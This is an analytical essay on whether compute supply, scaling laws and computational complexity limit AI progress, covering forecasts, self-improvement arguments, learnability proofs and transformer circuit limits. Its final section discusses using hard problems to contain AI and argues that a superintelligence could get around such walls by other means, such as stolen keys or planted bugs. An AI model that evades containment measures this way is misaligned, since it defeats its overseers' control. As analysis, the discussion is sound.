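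Ord objects that efficiency gains change only the constant in front of the power law, and that computer scientists aren't impressed by someone who keeps lowering the constant of an intractable algorithm. This is a fair point about a constant that falls once, but a constant that falls by a factor of three every year affects a forecast as much as hardware that gets three times as fast every year. The table uses Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 to calculate how long it takes to halve the loss.

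| Growth in training compute | Years to halve the loss, algorithms unchanged | Years to halve the loss, algorithms 3 times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 10 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 times a year | 15 | 6.9 |

As long as the supply of compute grows exponentially, a power law with an exponent of 20 produces slow, steady improvement. Chess programs improved this way, even though each extra level of search took six times as much compute.

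The two sources of growth aren't independent. Thompson and colleagues suspected that finding better algorithms takes more compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) supports this, reporting that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or serving users. If compute supply grows more slowly, efficiency gains may slow too, and the right-hand column would be too optimistic.

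Efficiency in running models has improved faster than efficiency in training them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This decline makes existing capabilities cheaper, but it doesn't measure how fast the best models improve.

### How fast supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may be only a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

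According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents spend much of their time reading stored data, as explained in the section on attention, so a forecast that counted only arithmetic operations would have missed more than a third of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale.

Leading companies can also increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold while the global stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This can't last. If a company started with 10% of the world's AI compute and grew its compute fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all the world's AI compute in just under five years.

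Money runs out on a similar schedule. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and is now close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth increasingly depends on investors and lenders.

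Electricity is a slower constraint. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. The compute of the largest data center has doubled every seven months and its power capacity about every ten, which implies that compute per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. If total compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, electricity use would grow about 1.75-fold. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would match the average consumption of the entire United States in about five years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, that found each bottleneck to current trends likely to be surmountable until 2030. That finding is consistent with this calculation, in which electricity becomes a serious problem only after 2030.

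### A slowdown forecast checked against 2026

Reasoning models offer a clearer test of premise 7 than ImageNet, because forecasters predicted that a specific shortage would cause a slowdown. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Companies train these models on text as usual, then by reinforcement learning (RL) on difficult problems, which teaches them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

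In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted that OpenAI had trained o3's reasoning with ten times the compute it had used for o1's four months earlier. If that pace continued, the compute used for reasoning training would catch up with that of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then have to fall to about fourfold a year, and progress "may slow down". The article also gave reasons why progress might not slow, such as better data and algorithms.

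*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) reports that letting a reasoning model use 100 times as much compute for its answers typically raised its score on a high school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more RL training took about 10,000 times as much training compute. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL training compute.

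These increases had added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL compute goes from 1% to 10% of the compute for ordinary training, the total rises by only 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that in July 2025 Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for ordinary training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which RL would no longer bring gains for little extra compute.

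Epoch AI's capabilities index can be used to check whether progress slowed. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 (136.6) to August 2025 (150), and by 14.9 points a year from then to June 2026 (162.5). Before reasoning models, it rose by about 6 points a year. Reasoning training probably caught up with ordinary training in compute around the time Epoch predicted, at least at xAI, but progress on the index didn't slow.

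The index then went nearly flat. Between late April and the start of September 2026, the best score rose by less than one point, when the trend implied about five. But it had also risen by only 0.3 points in over three months between August and mid-November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro raised it by almost three at once. The index data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose time horizon on METR's tasks stayed on a rapid trend. Progress may have slowed in the summer of 2026, but a gap between releases explains the data at least as well.

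Ord's forecast is harder to score because a "jump" has no defined size. The index rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and 2.9 points from o3 to GPT-5, and Ord estimated that each step took about ten times as much RL compute. At that rate, a further hundredfold increase would add six to nine points. The index actually rose 12.5 points from GPT-5 to June 2026. The difference is within the error of such a crude conversion, and companies don't publish their RL compute. It is therefore only weak evidence that something besides more RL contributed, perhaps better algorithms, larger base models or longer reasoning.

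Reasoning models surprised anyone who extrapolated from scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor on science and mathematics questions without much more training compute. Even a perfect power-law fit to the models of 2020–2023 would have described a method that was about to become less central.

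### When the forecast is sound

Combining a power law with a supply limit works best for forecasting inputs. Epoch based its claim that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months only on the size and growth rate of the largest training runs. The claim that Anthropic's spending won't quadruple every year through 2029 is of the same kind, and deserves about 95% confidence. Neither claim requires an exponent that links compute to capability.

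Forecasting capability requires that exponent, and an error in it matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. If the true exponent is 9 and a forecast uses 14, the estimated compute is too high by a factor of 32 for a twofold improvement and 100,000 for a tenfold improvement. Lenstra and Verheul's factoring forecast avoided the worst of this error because it started from a measured record and extrapolated a modest distance along a curve for one stable method. Thompson and colleagues' projection for 5% error extrapolated five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the best system of the day, using a slope fitted across many different methods.

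A sound version of this argument would fit the curve to recent systems that share a method and project no further than 10 to 100 times more compute. It would use a measure that people pay for and count efficiency gains as part of supply. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short gwern.net post, usefully proposes that returns are diminishing in the relevant sense only when results fall below what the known power laws predict, since needing ten times the compute for the next step is normal.

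This method gives only mild support for a slowdown over the next year. Chip sales are growing less than half as fast as in 2023, and cloud companies are spending all the cash they generate, but algorithms are still improving and AI systems now help improve them. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the best score on Epoch's index will rise by less than seven points during 2027, half its recent rate.

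## Arguments that general intelligence is computationally intractable

Some writers go beyond predicting a slowdown and argue from complexity theory that no feasible amount of compute will produce certain kinds of AI, such as a machine that keeps improving itself faster and faster, a machine that learns to behave like a person, or a language model that can do long calculations reliably. Many of them are arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

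### Self-improvement when each step is harder

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, starting an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Ramez Naam disputed this in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), arguing that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Suppose that designing a mind of ability I takes effort proportional to I², and that a team of ability 1 builds an AI of ability 2. The AI does twice as much work as the team in the same time, so it can build a successor about 40% more able than itself. The next gain is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so ability never exceeds 4.

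The arithmetic is right, but Naam assumes that each AI starts its design from scratch, whereas real researchers reuse earlier work. If effort accumulates, the same rule gives abilities of 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and the gain per round approaches 2 instead of zero. Naam also holds hardware fixed. The table shows long-run growth in ability when earlier work carries over, under three assumptions about compute.

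| Effort to reach ability I | Fixed compute | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows in proportion to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | exponential | faster than exponential | infinite in a finite time |
| I² | same gain every year | 2.5-fold a year | exponential |
| I³ | ever smaller gains | 1.6-fold a year | same gain every year |
| eᴵ | ever smaller gains | about one unit a year | ever smaller gains |

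Naam is right that on fixed hardware, problems much harder than those in the top row don't produce a takeoff. But ability has no ceiling in any of these cases, and an AI that earns money for its owner or designs better chips pushes growth toward the last column. Ability also doesn't have to grow without limit to matter. The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Good's idea requires only that improvement continue well past the human level.

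Nobody knows which row is correct, and the question may not have a definite answer yet. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence on one scale is linear on a logarithmic scale. The claim that "designing intelligence is an N² problem" could mean almost anything until somebody defines a unit of intelligence.

Walsh makes two arguments similar to Naam's. First, if each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, total improvement stays bounded however many generations there are. Second, even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially, or solve undecidable problems, for which no program gives the right answer on every input. Walsh concedes that AI mostly uses heuristics, rules of thumb that work on typical cases, but argues that their quality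 also has fundamental limits. The known limits of this kind, such as Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT, concern guarantees for every input, so they constrain performance much less on the inputs people care about.

Walsh argued against runaway growth but expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. One of Walsh's supporting claims now looks wrong. In 2016 Walsh saw no reason why a system that learns tasks well should also be able to improve its learning algorithm, and noted that deep learning had not improved itself. By autumn 2026, AI agents had written attention programs that beat the best human-written ones on some inputs, and METR had judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but only weak evidence about whether the process will run away.

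### Equal bounds, unequal abilities

Gwern describes a more general form of Naam's argument. In this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others, gains only slightly more, and changes the world only slightly. The conclusion follows from the premises, but every premise is doubtful.

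The biggest gap in these arguments is that complexity bounds apply to people as well as machines. Suppose a bound keeps every agent from solving problems larger than size 100 in a day. If people manage size 40 and a machine manages size 95, both obey the bound and the machine is far ahead. To show that machines can't pull far ahead, one has to show that people are already near the limit. People are near it in noughts and crosses, where any careful adult plays perfectly, but they weren't in chess. Walsh grants that we have no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but adds that we have little reason to think the limit is far above it.

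Gwern also lists ways around a growth rate, which vary a lot in strength.

| Way around | Where it works | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller constant factors | Polynomial costs: at n³, a program 1,000 times as fast handles 10 times the size | Exponential costs: at 2ⁿ, the same speedup adds only 10 to n |
| More hardware | The same polynomial costs, for an agent that can buy or earn compute | Exponential costs again, and any plan that needs compute faster than factories can supply it |
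| Approximate answers | Route planning: a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest | Finding a secret key or proving that a chip has no fault |
| A different problem | Warehouses, where barcodes on the floor tell robots where they are | A fixed question, such as whether one particular theorem is true |
| Large rewards for small advantages | Races, markets and games with one winner | Tasks that pay in proportion to the improvement, such as saving fuel |

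The last row holds even when the compute required grows exponentially. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with a 2016 program's 3,358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94% per game and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The program got this advantage from search, even though its compute grows exponentially with search depth.

Chess is a favorable example, however, because it has no luck and a clear winner. Gwern's evidence outside games is less rigorous. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without seeming 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Extra neurons seem to have brought diminishing returns, but people still transformed the planet. People also have hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so we can't attribute that to neurons alone.

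The ability to copy AI systems is a better objection to these arguments than any in the table. An AI no better than a skilled person at any task would still change the economy if a company could run a million copies of it, and no complexity bound rules that out.

The essay also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, who argued that because mathematical problems are hard, people who work at their boundary "need never fear for lack of work". In autumn 2026, AI systems moved that boundary when they refuted the conjectures about 3SUM and satisfiability. Human theorists still had plenty to do, simplifying the proofs and working out what followed, so Myhrvold's conclusion has held so far. But his reasoning was wrong, because the hardness of the problems gave humans no special protection.

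### A proof about learning from human examples

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer the most formal argument of this kind. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, and a suitable program of limited length definitely exists.

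The standard for success is very low. The program must choose a human-like behavior slightly more often than chance, where "slightly" means by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The learning method may even fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can meet this standard in polynomial time. Their proof runs as follows:

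1. Start from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these examples as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behavior.
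3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If one of them clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program exists. If none does, no such program exists.
5. The fast learning method has now solved an NP-hard problem quickly. If no fast algorithm for NP-hard problems exists, even one that uses randomness, then neither does the learning method.

They conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that look human in casual tests, and that AGI is not inevitable.

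*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in step 2. The proof requires a method that can learn from examples drawn from any source a computer can sample efficiently, including artificial puzzles, but Dr. Ingenia has the much weaker requirement of a method that can learn from examples of human behavior. Because the proof uses no facts about people, every step still goes through if "human behavior" is replaced with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", yet neural networks learned that task in 2012. The same is true of "whether a picture's average brightness is above 128", which is trivial to learn.

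The remaining theorem is that no fast method learns every efficiently samplable distribution, if the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems hold. This is true and was already familiar. For example, nobody expects a learning method to predict the output of a good cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random.

Repairing the proof would require showing that human behavior itself contains something unlearnable. A natural argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they wrote down, learning may be easy, and removing those notes would make the task unnatural. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable, and nobody has proved that it is.

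Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that AI systems built in practice fail even the low standard in the theorem. We can check this claim against language models, because writing is human behavior and these models predict it. By the scaling formula in the previous section, Chinchilla typically gave about a 14% chance to the token that the human author wrote next, far better than a blind guess among tens of thousands of tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues say that such systems must still be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but the definition in their theorem weights situations by how often they occur, so a program can fail in an enormous number of very rare situations and still behave acceptably nearly all the time.

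This test covers only text, and a result at one problem size can't refute a theorem about growth. The mathematics that AI systems did in 2026 doesn't test the claim, because the claim is about resemblance to people, and a proof that no human found is hardly evidence of such resemblance.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply and finds that surprisingly many are claims about learning from feasible amounts of data. Such claims are easier to test when they are about a specific task. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any model trained only on text, but GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic within the year.

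Guerzhoy also points out that humans exist, so if no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* accepts the second possibility. It suggests that evolution found the hard part of intelligence by luck, and that we see a planet where this happened because planets where it didn't have no observers. On that view, engineers could reach superhuman intelligence only by reverse engineering the hard part of the brain and copying it. Language models reached their present abilities without such copying, which counts against the idea, although they learned from text that human brains produced.

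Evolution only had to produce a brain of one particular size, and no asymptotic claim rules out success at one size. This is a simpler answer than either of Guerzhoy's options. In the comments, the post's author agreed that designing AGI might take exponential effort in general and still be feasible at the human level.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Sikka and Sikka's argument is about running a language model, not training one. A model of width d that reads N tokens does roughly N²·d arithmetic operations, whatever the tokens mean. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, did exactly 109,243,372,873 operations each time they gave it a different 17-token prompt. They then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that computers can solve some problems in, say, n³ steps but not in n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a task of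 "O(n³) or higher" will unavoidably produce false answers, and that a second model can't reliably check them.

The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that some problems take more computation than a language model does per token, but it doesn't show that any particular task is one of them. "Hallucination Stations" gives examples that are poor candidates. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes at most about n³ multiplications, but writing the matrices in a prompt takes at least 2n² tokens. The paper's formula is N²·d operations per token, where N is the prompt length and d is the model's embedding dimension. The model therefore does at least 4n⁴·d operations, which is more than n³ at every size.

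Their example of checking a route through 20 cities has a similar problem. They assume that the checker may not use any shortcut and so must consider all of the roughly 10¹⁷ possible routes. A standard algorithm from the 1960s finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, less than 1% of the computation the small Llama model does to read 17 tokens. Specialized programs have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities.

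A more basic difficulty is that the fixed computation budget applies to each token, not to the whole answer. A processor also does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but it can do a calculation of any length by running for more cycles. A reasoning model does the same when it writes intermediate steps and reads them back. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each step has the same limited power, but that is equally true of a processor. Their better reason is that they think the token budget is far too small for many tasks.

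Whether a token budget is too small depends on the task, and for the Tower of Hanoi the limit can be calculated. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Parshin Shojaee, Samy Bengio and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models did well with few disks, but their accuracy collapsed as disks were added. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a million-token window can hold the full list of moves for at most 16 disks.

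Mistakes would probably stop a model sooner. If it gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.99% of the time, it solves the 10-disk puzzle about 90% of the time and the 16-disk puzzle about once in 700 attempts. Accumulated errors therefore limit long written calculations regardless of how computation per token grows.

Neither limit matters much if the model can run code. A program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks is a few lines long, so the model only has to write those lines and an ordinary processor can run them. Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for "LLM-based agents" as well as for models, but they don't count the operations performed by an agent's tools. They acknowledge that composite systems may get around the limits, and nearly all agents are now composite systems.

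Their claim about checking has also had a fair test, in which one model found the 3SUM algorithm and another checked the main theorems in Lean, which rejects false steps. Finding an argument can be very hard even when checking it is easy. The claim still holds for problems with no short evidence of correctness. If NP-hard problems have no such evidence for their negative answers, as most theorists believe, no agent, human or AI, can quickly confirm every claim that a route is the shortest.

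Other theorems about false answers rest on the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. They show that every model must be wrong about something, but a model that failed only on questions nobody asks would satisfy them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions that theorems of this type need careful interpretation before anyone applies them in practice.

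### What one pass can compute

Counting operations can overstate what a transformer can compute in a single pass. A pass includes billions of operations, but they happen in a fixed number of layers, so the transformer can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this limit by proving that if the numbers inside a transformer have about log n digits, a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can simulate one pass over n tokens. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on.

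Threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can count, sort and multiply, but theorists think that some simple tasks are beyond them. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone shuffles the cups n times. If a standard conjecture is true, these circuits can't compute the ball's final position for every n. In that case, a model that has to answer in one token can't track the ball through arbitrarily long sequences, but a model that writes down the ball's position after each shuffle can, because each step is simple.

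A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many shuffles it can combine, but this is no obstacle at any length that fits in today's context windows. It could combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 20 rounds for a million shuffles. If each round used two layers, 40 layers would be enough, and Mistral Medium 3.5 has 88. However, training often doesn't find this method.

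The limit matters much more for tasks whose steps no one knows how to combine in advance, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program does. Each step of the program depends on the exact result of the one before. If no shortcut exists, a pass through 88 layers can compute only a short run of steps, while the program may take millions.

Writing intermediate steps removes this limit as well. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a suitable transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and the number of tokens can be impractically large. But they do show that reasoning tokens extend what a model can compute, a question Sikka and Sikka left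 to intuition, so a limit proved for one pass doesn't carry over to a model that writes before it answers.

### Hard problems as walls

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes using intractability to contain AI. Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Complexity theory does define hard problems, and Adams argues that these stop every solver, however clever. Adams finds it reassuring that they limit powerful AI systems as well as people, and suggests building barriers out of them, as cryptographers do.

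The complaint that intelligence is poorly defined is fair, and it applies to Naam's model as much as to predictions of superintelligence. But forecasters can avoid the term by naming tasks and measuring how well systems do them, as METR does with its time horizons. For example, a warning that AI will soon find serious flaws in widely used software is definite without any theory of intelligence.

Computational hardness is also a weaker barrier than Adams suggests. Adams's examples are the traveling salesman problem, satisfiability and packing a bag with the most valuable items. All three are NP-hard, but computers routinely solve large practical instances of the first two. A cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key, not just in some instances, and no one has proved that any cipher meets this requirement, even assuming that P and NP differ.

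Adams makes a testable prediction that strong AI will not make cryptography obsolete. This has mostly held so far: Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses about seven months after the essay appeared, but these did not affect the newest standards. An engineer who wanted to use a hard problem to contain an AI would now have to consider which problem to choose and how much effort AI systems had already put into breaking it.

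Even an unbreakable cipher doesn't protect data from an attacker who can get it another way. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, gets at encrypted data by intercepting computers in the mail to plant bugs, stealing keys, tapping cables between data centers and exploiting flaws in the surrounding software. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that a superintelligence might never crack the key to somebody's bitcoin wallet but would have other ways to get what it wanted.

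A hardness theorem limits an AI most when the AI must solve a specific problem, needs an exact answer, and faces an opponent who picks the hard cases. Decrypting a recorded message meets all three conditions if the key is well chosen and nobody leaks it. Curing a disease, running a company, or designing the next AI model generally meets none of them, because there are many ways to succeed and an imperfect answer can be good enough.
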